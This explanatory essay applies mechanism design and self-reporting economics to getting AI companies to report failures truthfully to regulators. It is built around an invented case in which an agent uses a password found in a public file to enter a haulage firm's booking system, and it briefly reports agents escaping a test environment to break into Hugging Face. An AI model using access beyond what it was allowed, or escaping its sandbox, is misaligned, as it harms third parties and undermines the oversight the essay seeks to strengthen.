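# Getting AI companies to report their own failures truthfully to a regulator

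## What does a company know about its AI's failures that a regulator does not?

In AI incident reporting, companies that build or run artificial intelligence systems tell a public authority when those systems fail. Airlines, drug makers and nuclear plants have long sent comparable reports to their regulators. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US standards agency, distinguishes reporting, a formal notice to a designated government body, from the broader practice of information sharing, a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Reporting depends on the company that had the failure, which usually learns of it first, may be the only one that ever does, and can lose a good deal by reporting it.

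In an invented example, a company has built an AI agent, a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps by running code, opening web pages and using other software. One night the company sets the agent to collect freight prices. The agent finds a password that a haulage firm has left in a public file, uses it to enter the firm's booking system, reads the prices there and finishes its task. It changes nothing and harms nobody, and the login looks ordinary to the haulage firm. Two days later, an engineer at the company who is investigating an unrelated alert reads the agent's log and sees what happened. Three colleagues discuss it in a chat channel, and one of them remembers something similar from the spring. By evening they have stopped the agent from using passwords it finds, but nobody outside the channel knows about the break-in.

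The company in this story is a developer, meaning that it trains AI models or builds systems on them. If it had sold the agent to a supermarket chain, and the chain had run it that night, the chain would be the deployer, meaning an organisation that runs an AI system in its own work or offers it to others. One company can be both. When they are separate, the chain may know what it asked for while the developer holds the log. The reporting company is whichever of them has the information and must decide whether to report it.

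An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The night at the haulage firm was a near miss, or close to one (a lawyer might call the entry itself a harm). Definitions vary, and Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count both as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare current definitions and find that most policy-oriented ones, including the "serious incident" of the European Union's AI Act, require harm to have happened. The narrow usage is helpful for studying reports because it separates events that usually have a victim, who may speak up, from near misses, which usually have none.

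Operational knowledge is what a company learns from running a system, through logs, alerts, complaints, test results and the accounts of its staff. In the haulage case, it consists of one log, one chat and what one person remembers of the spring.

### What a regulator can see unaided

Without the company's help, a regulator learns of AI failures from harm that happens in public, complaints, lawsuits and journalists' reporting. The two best-known public collections of AI incidents draw mainly on the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database, to which volunteers contribute, and 9,218 in the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

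Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six stages that a case must pass through to enter such a collection. The harm must be detectable, someone must recognise it as an AI failure, and a record of it must survive. The record must then reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. Losses compound from stage to stage. If each stage let through half the cases, a figure chosen for illustration, fewer than two in a hundred would arrive. The haulage case passes the first three stages inside the company but stops at the fourth, because the record doesn't reach anyone who reports it. The cases that do arrive are skewed towards sudden, dramatic events described in English. A credit-scoring model that marks down applicants from certain postcodes can run for years and be retired without anyone identifying the pattern.

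One study of chatbots and self-harm gives some idea of how much more a company can know about its AI's failures than outsiders do. It estimated how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. The estimate was about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, while the AI Incident Database held two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025. The two counts measure somewhat different things, since a bad answer is far more common than an injury that reaches the press, and the estimate is rough. It rests on OpenAI's published figure that around 0.15% of its users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and on OpenAI's scores for how well successive models responded, both extrapolated to all chatbots. If OpenAI had not published those numbers, outsiders would have had little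 beyond the handful of press cases.

The same study shows why a regulator also needs to know how often a system ran without trouble. By its estimates, the conversations in which users sought this kind of support grew from about 4 million to 12 million between the two years. The share that went badly therefore fell from roughly 60% to 33%, even though the number that went badly rose. A regulator with only the count of bad answers would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to. If it also knew the total number of conversations, it would see that the average conversation had become safer while the total harm grew, and would probably regulate differently. Companies routinely have that total, but for most kinds of AI harm nobody else does.

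### What stays inside the company

Near misses are the clearest example, because they leave no victim to complain. A company also knows more about what caused a failure, because nearly all the information an investigator needs to explain it is in the company's files. This includes what Sidhu and colleagues call technical context, such as how users interacted with the system, which actions an agent took and who changed its permissions. It also includes organisational context: design changes after release, the risks that managers had decided to accept, and how a warning was supposed to reach senior managers.

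The company also holds the record of what staff knew and when. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then published a summary. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list what outsiders still needed to know, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had received, how long the company took to notice, and whether anything similar had happened before. Earlier incidents matter in the haulage case too, where a colleague's remark about the spring suggests that the accident may be part of a pattern. That remark exists only in a chat channel.

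But a company doesn't know everything about its own systems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that developers and deployers have detailed logs of their own failures but hardly any of their competitors'. If agents from five companies picked up stray passwords in the same month, no single company could notice the pattern, but a regulator that received reports from all of them could.

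### What a report costs, and who gains from it

Suppose the engineers take the haulage break-in to the company's management, and management considers telling the regulator. Several losses could follow.

- The regulator may fine the company for the failure. Wei and Heim point out that a voluntary channel meant for learning will not work if the prospect of fines frightens off the people who would use it.
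- Lawsuits come next. The haulage firm cannot sue over a break-in it has never heard of, and a report may end up as evidence. Opinions differ on how much this matters. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that incident reports could open the way to litigation, while an expert from the Future Society, a policy group, argued that a well-designed system lowers the risk, because companies in court have to show that they acted reasonably.
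- Customers who read about an agent that lets itself into other people's systems may buy a different one.
- Investors may mark the company down. A fall of one per cent takes $200 million from the owners of a company worth $20 billion.
- A useful report describes how the system works and where it breaks, which helps rivals. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) traces under-reporting to this fear of exposing intellectual property and gives the weak verification of the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent.
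- Finally, the regulator may order changes: a feature withdrawn, a release postponed, a round of testing that the company had not budgeted for.

Disclosure cost means everything on this list except the fine. Separating the fine is useful because the regulator sets it and can lower or waive it, while most of the rest depends on courts, customers, investors and competitors.

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, observe that developers may withhold information unless they have some assurance that competitors will expose themselves to the same risks. Arnold and Llerena add that, while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to securities disclosures, the documents that listed companies publish for investors,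 and found only 33 (1.7%) that the company itself had reported. This is weak evidence of concealment, because these documents need to cover only what matters to investors, and most single incidents are too small to qualify. But it suggests that a safety regulator can't rely on investor disclosures to learn about AI failures.

The company gains little from reporting to offset these costs, because it has already learned from the failure and changed the agent. A report would benefit other developers whose agents have the same habit, those developers' customers, the regulator, and the haulage firm, which could change its password. Suppose, for illustration, that ten developers, including this company, have agents with this weakness, that a warning would save each of the other nine $3 million, and that reporting would cost the company $5 million. The report would save the other developers $27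 million in total, but the company would lose $5 million by making it.

A published safety lesson is what economists call a public good, because one person's use of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to keep anyone from using it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. *Friedrich von Hayek and mechanism design* (Maskin, 2015) quotes even Hayek, a defender of markets, conceding that public goods "cannot be confined to those who are willing to pay for them". Published lessons about AI failures are therefore likely to be scarce, and the AI Incident Database was founded on the argument that without a collective memory of failures, companies keep making the same mistakes.

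A confidential report can be shared with only a few developers, and Kolt and colleagues propose passing safety information only to those who contribute some themselves. That would give companies a selfish reason to take part, but it would leave other developers, who may be the least careful, without the warning. A company may also benefit from reporting by gaining a reputation for candour, or by making it less likely that a competitor's accident turns the public against the whole industry. These benefits are slow and uncertain, while the disadvantages of reporting are immediate.

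### Why the knowledge does not travel by itself

Hayek (1945) described a general version of this problem in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He argued that an economy relies largely on "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", which is scattered among the people on the spot and never held in full by a central authority. Much of this knowledge is lost in statistics, which lump together cases whose differences matter. A quarterly total of "unauthorised access events", for example, would leave out everything of interest about the haulage break-in. Hayek's remedy was to leave decisions to the person on the spot and let prices convey the little that others need to know. That remedy works badly here because no price changes when an agent has a near miss, and much of the danger falls on outsiders whom the company has no commercial reason to consider. Maskin notes that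 the formal results supporting Hayek assume there are no such side effects. Some of the knowledge therefore has to reach an authority. Leonid Hurwicz took the argument further in 1972 when, as Myerson (2007) recounts in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, he asked what incentive people have to communicate their information at all. Those who hold the knowledge need a reason to pass it on truthfully, and nothing guarantees that they have one.

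Myerson says that people need a reason both to share honestly what they know and to make efforts that others cannot observe. Looking for one's own failures is one of those efforts, so a regulator may never learn of a failure because the company didn't look for it, even if the company honestly reports everything it knows.

The company may never find out about a failure. If the engineer had ignored the unrelated alert, nobody would have read the log before it was deleted. Sometimes the cause is bad luck or imperfect tools. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), the developer Anthropic missed one of four incidents in its first scan. A company can also choose to know less, by keeping logs for a week instead of a year or by testing less. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena see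 the same danger in any law that ties the duty to report to a risk assessment without setting a minimum standard for the assessment. Raising the fine for silence would not fix this and could make it worse, because a company can avoid the fine by not learning of its failures.

The company may also find out and stay silent. Management reads the engineers' note, weighs the consequences of reporting described above against the small chance that the haulage firm ever notices, and files the note away. The regulator can't distinguish this from ignorance, because no report arrives in either case, but the remedies differ. Here people who know the facts have decided to stay silent, and changing the consequences of silence or candour might change their decision.

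A company can also file a report that misleads the regulator without saying anything false. It could say that an agent "briefly accessed a third party's website", give the correct date, and leave out the password and the episode in the spring. The regulator would probably close the file, believing it knew what had happened. Kolt and colleagues count both inaccurate and incomplete reports as misreporting, whether or not they are intentional. Incomplete reports are harder to catch because they contain no false statement to disprove.

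## What did Hurwicz show, and does it apply to incident reports?

Hurwicz's 1972 paper *On Informationally Decentralized Systems* concerns people who trade goods, and it shows that no trading rules can combine three attractive properties. Outside economics, he is best known for the claim that people have no incentive to share their local information truthfully with a central authority. That wording goes back to October 2007, when Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the Nobel prize in economics and The Economist's *Intelligent design* (2007) credited him with observing "a lack of incentive for people to share their information with the government truthfully". This summary is fair but omits all the conditions of his result, and whether the result applies to a company with an AI failure to report depends on those conditions.

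The observation that people can gain by giving false information is older than 1972. Paul Samuelson wrote of public goods in 1954 that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals", a line that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) quotes in explaining the prize. Hurwicz turned the observation into something an economist could prove. *The Hurwicz Program, Past and Suggestions for the Future* (Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2018) traces his interest to the debates about socialism, in which economists argued over whether a planner could uncover information scattered among many people and use it well. Hurwicz began from the properties a society might want and asked whether any system could have them, rather than comparing particular systems.

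### Messages and an outcome rule

Hurwicz called such a system a mechanism. It consists of the messages that participants may send and a fixed rule that assigns an outcome to every possible set of messages. In a sealed-bid auction, the messages are bids, and the rule gives the object to the highest bidder at a stated price. In incident reporting, the message is a report or silence, and the outcome is the regulator's response, which may be nothing, a fine, an order to withdraw a feature, or a warning to other developers.

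In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguishes an outcome from its payoff, which is how much a participant likes or dislikes that outcome. Legislation can directly change the rule that determines outcomes, but it can change payoffs only through that rule. For example, a parliament could halve the fine for the haulage break-in, but it could not decree how much the company minds losing a customer.

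A mechanism is incentive compatible when no participant gains by misreporting what it knows. In symbols, let t be what a participant truly knows or wants, t′ anything else it might claim, and r the reports of everyone else. Write x(t, r) for the outcome that follows from those reports, and u(x, t) for the value of outcome x to a participant whose true information is t. The mechanism is incentive compatible if

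u(x(t, r), t) ≥ u(x(t′, r), t)

for every t, t′ and r. Honesty has to be the best choice whatever the others report, which is a demanding standard. The lies that it covers are of a particular sort. The participant pretends to be somebody it could have been, and acts the part so consistently that no observer can tell the pretence from honesty. A buyer who badly wants coffee can behave exactly like a buyer who is lukewarm about it.

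### The theorem of 1972

The theorem concerns classical economies with a finite number of participants. "Classical" means roughly the textbook case, in which people own goods, have well-behaved tastes and may exchange what they own. For economies of this kind, Hurwicz proved that no mechanism has all of the following properties:

- It is incentive compatible.
- It has a no-trade option, so that everyone ends up at least as well off as by keeping what they had. Economists also call this the participation constraint: nobody may do worse than by staying out of the arrangement.
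- It is Pareto efficient: when everyone follows the rules, no other feasible outcome would make one person better off without making another worse off.

Ledyard (1978), in *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information*, states that there is an exchange economy in which participants can profitably distort their information under any decentralised mechanism that is efficient and has a no-trade option. This is weaker than the popular version of the claim, because many people in many markets may still have no reason to lie, though no such mechanism rules out profitable lying in every case. Ledyard credits Roberts with a similar example for public goods.

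A small invented market shows why. A roaster buys coffee from a grower. Once the roaster has q sacks, another is worth 120 − 10q dollars to it. Once the grower has produced q sacks, another costs 10q dollars to produce. (Fractions of a sack are allowed.) If both declare these figures honestly, they trade six sacks at $60 each, stopping where the next sack is worth exactly what it costs to produce. The roaster pays $360 for coffee worth $540 to it and gains $180. The grower spends $180 producing the six sacks and also gains $180.

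Suppose the roaster instead declares that every sack is worth exactly $40 to it. This declared demand meets the grower's costs at four sacks, and the price falls to $40. The roaster pays $160 for coffee that is really worth $400 to it, gaining $240, while the grower's gain drops to $80. The two sacks no longer sold were together worth $40 more to the roaster than they cost the grower, and that benefit is lost. If the roaster had openly refused to pay the market price, the grower or the authorities might have objected. By understating its demand, it gets the same result while appearing to follow the rules.

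Under any pricing rule that is efficient and lets both sides walk away, at least one side does better by lying. When the roaster declares $40 a sack, efficiency requires a trade of four sacks, and the rule can't charge the roaster more than $160, because a roaster who really valued the coffee that way would then refuse to trade. The false declaration guarantees the roaster a gain of at least $240. By the same reasoning, the grower can guarantee itself $240 by declaring that every sack costs it exactly $80. For honesty to be best for both, an honest trade would have to give each of them at least $240, or $480 together, but it creates only $360.

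Each condition in the theorem matters. If a rule forbids all trade, nobody gains by lying and everyone keeps what they had, but the rule wastes the $360. A rule that hands everything to one trader also leaves nothing to gain by lying, and it is efficient, but the other trader would refuse to take part. The number of traders matters too, because a single roaster among thousands can hardly move the price. Postlewaite and Schmeidler note that participants in large economies usually gain little by misstating their demand.

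### From impossible to best attainable

In response to the theorem, economists asked how close to efficiency truthful rules could come. The revelation principle, which several researchers found independently in the 1970s, made this question manageable. Suppose any mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, meaning that each participant's behaviour is the best reply to everyone else's. According to the principle, a mechanism that simply asks people for their information and makes honesty their best reply can achieve the same outcome.

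To prove the principle, suppose that under some set of rules a participant with information t sends the message m(t), which may be a lie. A new mechanism can ask for the information itself and, when told t, do whatever the old rules did on receiving m(t). Claiming t′ in the new mechanism then has the same effect as sending m(t′) in the old one. The participant could have sent m(t′) before and preferred not to, so it has no reason to claim t′ now. The principle therefore lets a designer consider only rules that give participants no reason to lie, without missing any better outcome. It does not mean that people tell the truth under existing rules.

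Myerson gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer, each with even odds, and each side knows only its own value. If the price splits the difference between the two declared values, a seller who values the object at $0 can expect $30 from honesty and $45 from claiming $80. Under the rule that loses the fewest worthwhile trades, if both sides are eager (a seller at $0, a buyer at $100), they trade at $50. If only one is eager, they trade five times in six, at a price that leaves the reluctant side just breaking even. Under this rule, an eager seller expects $33.33 whether honest or lying. One time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides fails to happen, and by the revelation principle no rules can lower that figure. Myerson and David Baron used the same method in 1982 to study how a regulator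 should treat a monopoly whose costs it doesn't know. The rules had to make honesty at least as profitable as lying, just as they had to stay within the budget.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves relaxed one of Hurwicz's conditions and found rules for funding public goods under which no one gains by lying. Suppose a bridge costs $100 and everyone else declares a total value of $70. If your declaration tips the decision towards building, you pay the remaining $30. Understating your value can only lose you a bridge worth more than $30 to you, and overstating it can only make you pay $30 for a bridge worth less than that. However, the payments don't generally add up to the cost of the bridge.

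Another way out is to drop the requirement that honesty be best whatever others do, and require only that each message be the best reply to the messages others actually send. Under this weaker standard, called Nash equilibrium, Groves, John Ledyard and others found many mechanisms that are efficient and leave everyone free to stay out. But Postlewaite and Schmeidler point out that the most general constructions require each participant to describe everybody's preferences, and that a slight deviation by one person can lead to very bad outcomes, including the confiscation of everything a participant owns.

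The Bayesian approach requires only that honesty be each participant's best choice on average, given what they believe about the others. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a fully efficient mechanism of this type in 1979. However, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that some participants would rather stay out once they know their own situation, so the mechanism works only if participation is mandatory. Where participation is voluntary and everyone must agree, the chance of funding a public good can shrink towards zero as the group grows, even when everybody knows that all could be better off with it. The Academy suggests this may be why English villages drained marshes and enclosed fields much earlier than French villages, where such projects required unanimity.

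Lancashire (2026) argues in *Beyond Hurwicz* that the impossibility applies only to direct mechanisms, in which participants state their information outright, and to indirect mechanisms that the revelation principle can reduce to direct ones. The proposed exceptions run in repeated rounds and conceal who wanted what. In the central example, Alice privately asks Bob to help lower the security of a shared system so that both save money. Bob agrees only if he trusts her enough to give up some protection. Choices like his show whether the system spends more on enforcement than its users need, without anyone declaring anything. Lancashire is writing about blockchains and similar networks, where no outside authority can punish cheating.

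Much of the argument is verbal, and it is too early to say whether it will hold up. Even if Lancashire is right, the exceptions offer little to an AI regulator, which is backed by courts and needs to know what happened at the haulage firm. A system that works by concealing its participants' information could not provide that information. One step in the argument does apply to a regulator deciding which companies to inspect. A system can't find out how trustworthy its members are by asking them, because the untrustworthy give the same answer as everyone else.

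### When the private information is an incident

Hurwicz's observation applies fairly easily to incident reports. The company whose agent broke into the booking system needs a reason to tell the regulator, and it has few. However, an incident differs from a taste for coffee in ways that affect the proof, so his theorem does not apply directly.

The proof relies on the roaster's ability to act as if it had any taste, since a taste leaves no trace. An incident is harder to hide because it may leave a log, a victim or an engineer who remembers it. A company whose agent has used a stolen password can't so easily pass for one whose agent has not, since the haulage firm's server recorded the login. Much of what a company knows about its failures is verifiable evidence, meaning information that it can withhold but that others can check once they have seen it. Such evidence rules out some lies, because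 a company can't produce the log of a clean test that it never ran. The company can still leave failures out of its reports, and what a regulator may infer from its silence is a separate problem. Evidence can also be destroyed. If nobody outside noticed a near miss and the company has deleted its log, the near miss is nearly as hard for others to verify as a preference.

Governments can also compel reports. The coffee proof depended on the freedom to walk away. A reporting duty weakens this participation constraint by taking most of that freedom from the company, though it can still withdraw its product from a country or never launch there. The mechanism of d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet gives some reason to expect more from compulsory schemes than from voluntary ones. But compelling a company to file a report does not make the report true, so the scheme must still give the company an incentive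 to be honest.

In the haulage case, only one party is informed. In the coffee market, two parties could each shade their declarations, and no rule could satisfy both. If the grower's costs were public, the rule could let the roaster buy as much as it liked at cost. The roaster would choose six sacks and have no reason to lie, the grower would break even, and nothing would be wasted. So a rule can get honesty from a single informed party, but in this example the roaster keeps the whole $360. A regulator that wants a company's private knowledge may likewise have to leave the company with something in return. With only one informed party, the regulator also loses a way to check reports, because the Nash constructions compare what participants say about one another, and no competitor can describe what the agent did that night.

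Penalties for silence have limits, so they may not make such a concession unnecessary. Myerson's lecture includes a model of what follows from limited penalties. A project needs $100 of other people's capital and returns $240 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. A careful manager succeeds half the time. A careless one succeeds a quarter of the time and gets $30 in private benefits. Nobody can observe care, so the investors can only pay the manager for success and take the manager's stake, A dollars, after a failure. The manager has reason to be careful only if the payment for success is at least 120 − A dollars. If the investors pay that minimum and the stake is below $60, the manager expects to gain 60 − A dollars and the investors expect to gain A − 40, so the investors expect to lose money unless the manager has at least $40 to lose.

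Searching its own logs for failures is this kind of hidden effort for a company. A regulator can't collect more in fines than the company has, and a statute may cap them far lower. The less a company stands to lose, the more of its incentive must come from rewards, which in a reporting scheme would usually mean lighter treatment for companies that search for failures and report them. Myerson also considers a manager who has no stake and may not refuse the job. The investors can then profit by paying the manager nothing and threatening severe punishment for failure. Myerson calls this a terrible solution and compares it to conscription.

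The theory also assumes that whoever runs the mechanism follows its rules. In the revelation principle, participants confide in a trustworthy mediator who uses their reports exactly as the plan prescribes. A regulator may be unable to commit itself in this way. It may promise leniency and then face a public demand for punishment after reading the report, or a court may order it to hand the report over. Myerson makes a similar point about investment, arguing that people hold back their capital unless they have credible guarantees that the government will not seize it. A company that expects the regulator to change the rule after reading its report will respond to the rule it expects, not the one in the statute.

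Finally, a safety regulator can settle for less than Pareto efficiency. It needs enough true reports to spot dangerous patterns and act on them, and it can tolerate some waste in getting them. In Myerson's example of the seller and the buyer, honesty became possible once the designer accepted that some worthwhile trades would fail. A regulator can make similar concessions, such as forgoing some fines.

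Hurwicz recalls in the lecture that even if every participant is truthful, in economies with harmful side effects, such as pollution, there may be no finite list of numbers guaranteed to convey enough information to reach an efficient outcome. The parallel with incident forms is loose, but a form with fixed boxes may have no place for the colleague's remark about the spring.

### Hiding an incident is an illegal move

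A company that conceals an incident it is legally required to report breaks an enforceable rule, unlike a buyer who understates demand. Hurwicz devoted much of the Nobel lecture to this kind of rule-breaking. The rules of a mechanism define the legal strategies, but people can also break those rules, and Hurwicz called the game that includes illegal moves the true game. He told Twin Cities Business, a Minnesota magazine, that this game was "the one like real life" and that whoever writes the rules should expect the players to try to cheat.

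A reporting scheme can look sound if its designer considers only legal strategies. Suppose a law halves the fine for companies that report within three days. Reporting promptly is then better than reporting late, but breaking the law by never reporting may be cheaper than either. Hurwicz rejected some economists' argument that a Nash equilibrium needs no enforcement because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. That argument compares each player's strategy only with other legal ones. On his definition, enforcement succeeds when the consequences of illegal strategies make them less attractive than legal ones.

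That comparison depends on what other companies do. Hurwicz observed that a normally law-abiding player may see no advantage in obeying the rules when everyone else breaks them. If competitors hide their failures, the only company that reports will look like the one with the dangerous product. The same law could therefore lead to nearly every company reporting or hardly any. Maskin's implementation theory covers the general problem of when a designer can find rules whose every equilibrium is a good one.

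Enforcement also needs people and money. Hurwicz used "genuine implementation" to mean the whole apparatus of legislation, funds, and information needed to put a rule into effect. Whether a society can implement a mechanism also depends on its members' values, and he gave American prohibition, which the authorities never managed to enforce, as a probable example of failure. An AI reporting law would need inspectors who can read an agent's log and have the authority to demand it.

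Those inspectors may be lazy, overworked, or hoping for a job at the company they inspect. The lecture takes its title from the Roman poet Juvenal's question, "Who will guard the guardians?" If every guard needs another guard, the chain never ends, but Hurwicz thought it could. Some officials, whom he called intervenors, have both the power to discipline others and ethical standards that rule out corruption. Ambition can also motivate officials to act against corruption. He described senior officials who advanced their own careers by setting up a sting operation against bribe-takers in an agency. Elected supervisors have to fear that voters will remove them if their inspectors do nothing. Three guards might also watch one another in a circle.

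Hurwicz called the evidence for this optimism "casual empiricism", and part of it looks doubtful for AI incidents. Voters can punish a regulator for a disaster they have read about. They are much less likely to punish it for ignoring near misses, because they don't see them any more than the regulator did. Even guards in a circle must each be able to see what the next is doing. In the haulage case, only the engineers in the chat channel could notice that the regulator had missed something.

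## Can penalties be set so that reporting is the cheaper choice?

Penalties can make reporting the cheaper choice if the fine is all a company loses by reporting. The fine for those who report must be no more than they would expect to lose by staying silent. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes how such a discount affects people's conduct and the cost of enforcement, with pollution, accidents and ordinary crime in mind. But an AI company that reports a failure may also lose customers and face lawsuits, and those losses can be so much larger than the fine that waiving it makes little difference.

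### A discount that leaves behaviour unchanged

In the model, a person can commit an act that does harm h to others and brings a private benefit b, which varies from person to person. An authority examines people at random with probability p, at a cost of c per examination. Examinations are always accurate, and anyone found to have committed the act pays a sanction s, which can't exceed some maximum, such as everything the person owns. For an AI company, the act might be releasing an agent without a final week of tests, and b the money saved. Kaplow and Shavell note that the results also hold when carelessness only sometimes causes harm and people report the harm itself, which is closer to an AI incident.

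Without self-reporting, a person who commits the act expects to pay ps, and so commits it whenever b is at least ps. Social welfare is the total benefit from the acts, minus the harm they do and the cost of examinations:

W = ∫ (b − h) f(b) db − pc

The integral runs over every b from ps upwards, f(b) describes how common each level of benefit is, and the population size is set to one. Gary Becker argued in 1968 that s should be as high as possible, because doubling the sanction and halving the number of examinations leaves ps unchanged and halves the cost of examinations.

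Now suppose that anyone who confesses pays a reduced sanction r and escapes examination. A person who has committed the act will confess if r is at most ps. (By convention, people who are indifferent tell the truth.) Let the authority set

r = ps

Committing the act now costs r for certain instead of ps on average. The two amounts are equal, so the same people commit the act as before, but the authority no longer needs to examine those who have confessed. F(ps) is the share of people whose benefit from the act is below ps, and who therefore don't commit it, so the cost of examinations falls from pc to pcF(ps).

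In an invented example, a regulator oversees 1,000 companies, examines one in five at $50,000 each, and fines a company $10 million for skipping the tests. The expected fine for skipping them is therefore $2 million, and 300 companies skip them because doing so is worth more than that to them. Without self-reporting, the regulator examines 200 companies, which costs $10 million. If it offers to accept $2 million from any company that confesses, all 300 confess, and it examines one in five of the other 700, which costs $7 million. The same companies skip the tests and the regulator collects the same $600 million in fines, but it saves $3 million on examinations.

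If r were higher, no one would confess. If it were lower, people would be better off confessing by more than they need to be, so the authority could carry out fewer examinations and everyone would still confess. The right discount is therefore s(1 − p), or $8 million off $10 million in the example, and it should be largest where detection is least likely. Kaplow and Shavell observed that real discounts are often modest even where the chance of punishment is well below one, and gave this as one reason many offenders don't come forward.

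If inspectors overlook three failures in ten, silence becomes less risky and r has to fall from $2 million to $1.4 million. Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Kaplow and Shavell (1991), in the working-paper version of *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that people who dislike risk will pay more than ps to avoid the gamble, so the authority can charge them more without changing what they do.

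Paperwork costs can cancel the saving. If each payment costs d to process, self-reporting saves money only when pc is greater than (1 − p)d. In the example, d has to be below $12,500. If the regulator examined only one company in fifty, the limit would be about $1,000, and few regulators could read a report on an AI failure for that. But this calculation leaves out the value of learning what happened, which is mostly what a safety regulator wants from a report.

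A more serious difficulty is that p varies between companies. Kaplow and Shavell mention that some people know from their own circumstances that they are unlikely to be detected. The company in the haulage case may put the chance at one in fifty. Silence then costs it $200,000 on average, far less than the $2 million offer calculated for the typical case. The offer instead attracts companies that would probably have been caught anyway.

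### Confessing to something smaller

A company can also confess to less than it did. Kaplow and Shavell deal with this in a version of the model with acts that do different amounts of harm. People report which act they committed, or that they committed none, and pay the sanction for whatever they report. The authority then examines each person with a probability that depends on their report. Because the revelation principle applies, Kaplow and Shavell need to consider only rules under which everyone reports truthfully.

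Under the best such rules, anyone whom an examination exposes as a liar pays the maximum, s, counting what they have already paid. Honest reporters pay nothing further, and those who truthfully report no harmful act pay nothing at all. The remaining problem is how often to check each kind of report. Write R for the highest sanction that any honest reporter pays and rᵢ for the sanction on act i. Someone who owes R but reports act i pays rᵢ at once and risks losing the remaining s − rᵢ. Honesty is no dearer than this lie if R is at most rᵢ + pᵢ(s − rᵢ), and the cheapest examination rate that achieves this is

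pᵢ = (R − rᵢ) / (s − rᵢ)

Suppose the maximum sanction is $50 million, and a company pays $10 million if it reports a harmful break-in and $2 million if it reports a near miss. The regulator then has to examine 20% of the companies that report nothing and about 17% of those that report a near miss. It doesn't need to examine those that report a harmful break-in, because they have nothing worse to hide. At those rates, a company responsible for a harmful break-in expects to lose $10 million whether it tells the truth, says nothing or calls the event a near miss.

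So in this example, a regulator has to examine companies that confess to something minor almost as often as companies that report nothing. If it accepted every report of having "briefly accessed a third party's website" without checking, companies would routinely use that sentence to report much worse events. The model also depends on examinations establishing what kind of act took place.

Kaplow and Shavell do not allow negative sanctions, so nobody is paid for honesty. They note in a footnote that rewards for telling the truth and for doing no harm could raise welfare further. They left rewards out because these ran contrary to actual practice, and add that their results would still hold if rewards were allowed up to some limit.

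### Adding the losses that are not fines

The model leaves out disclosure cost, D, which is the commercial loss other than the fine. Let q be the chance that a report to the regulator becomes public. Let p now be the chance that a failure comes to light even though the company kept silent, whether through an inspector, a victim or a journalist. Assume that such exposure always brings both the fine and D.

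A company that reports pays r for certain and loses D with probability q. A company that stays silent loses s + D with probability p. Reporting therefore costs no more than silence when

r + qD ≤ p(s + D)

This is the reporting condition. If D is zero, it reduces to Kaplow and Shavell's rule. Moving the terms in D to one side gives (q − p)D ≤ ps − r, which shows when the commercial loss matters. If a report is no more likely to become public than a hidden failure, D is no obstacle, however large it is. If reports are public and hidden failures seldom come out, D counts almost in full against reporting. (An order to withdraw a feature can follow even a confidential report, so its cost belongs with r.)

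A hypothetical company would lose $30 million if a failure became public. A hidden failure has a 20% chance of coming out, and the fine for concealing it is $1 million, the maximum in California's frontier AI law. If every report becomes public, reporting costs the company $30 million even if the regulator imposes no fine for reported failures. Staying silent has an expected cost of 0.2 × $31 million, or $6.2 million, of which the fine contributes only $200,000.

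The table shows how much each quantity would have to change for reporting to cost no more than silence, with the others held fixed and no fine for companies that report. The last column does the same for a near miss that has only a 2% chance of becoming known, where silence costs $620,000.

| What changes | Starting value | Needed for an incident (p = 0.2) | Needed for a near miss (p = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
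| Chance that a report becomes public, q | 1 | about 0.21 or less | about 0.02 or less |
| Fine for concealment, s | $1 million | at least $120 million | at least $1.47 billion |
| Chance that a hidden failure comes out, p | 0.2 or 0.02 | about 0.97 | about 0.97 |
| Commercial loss when concealment comes out | $30 million | about $149 million, five times as much | about $1.5 billion, fifty times as much |

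Smaller changes can work together. Reporting and silence would each cost $15 million on average if half of all reports stayed confidential, the fine for concealment were $20 million, and hidden failures came out 30% of the time.

Confidentiality looks like the most practical single remedy for the incident, since a regulator could plausibly keep four out of five reports out of the newspapers. A fine of $120 million is conceivable for a large developer but would need a different law. The fivefold loss would require customers and investors to punish a cover-up far more severely than the failure itself. Some might, but no regulator can guarantee that.

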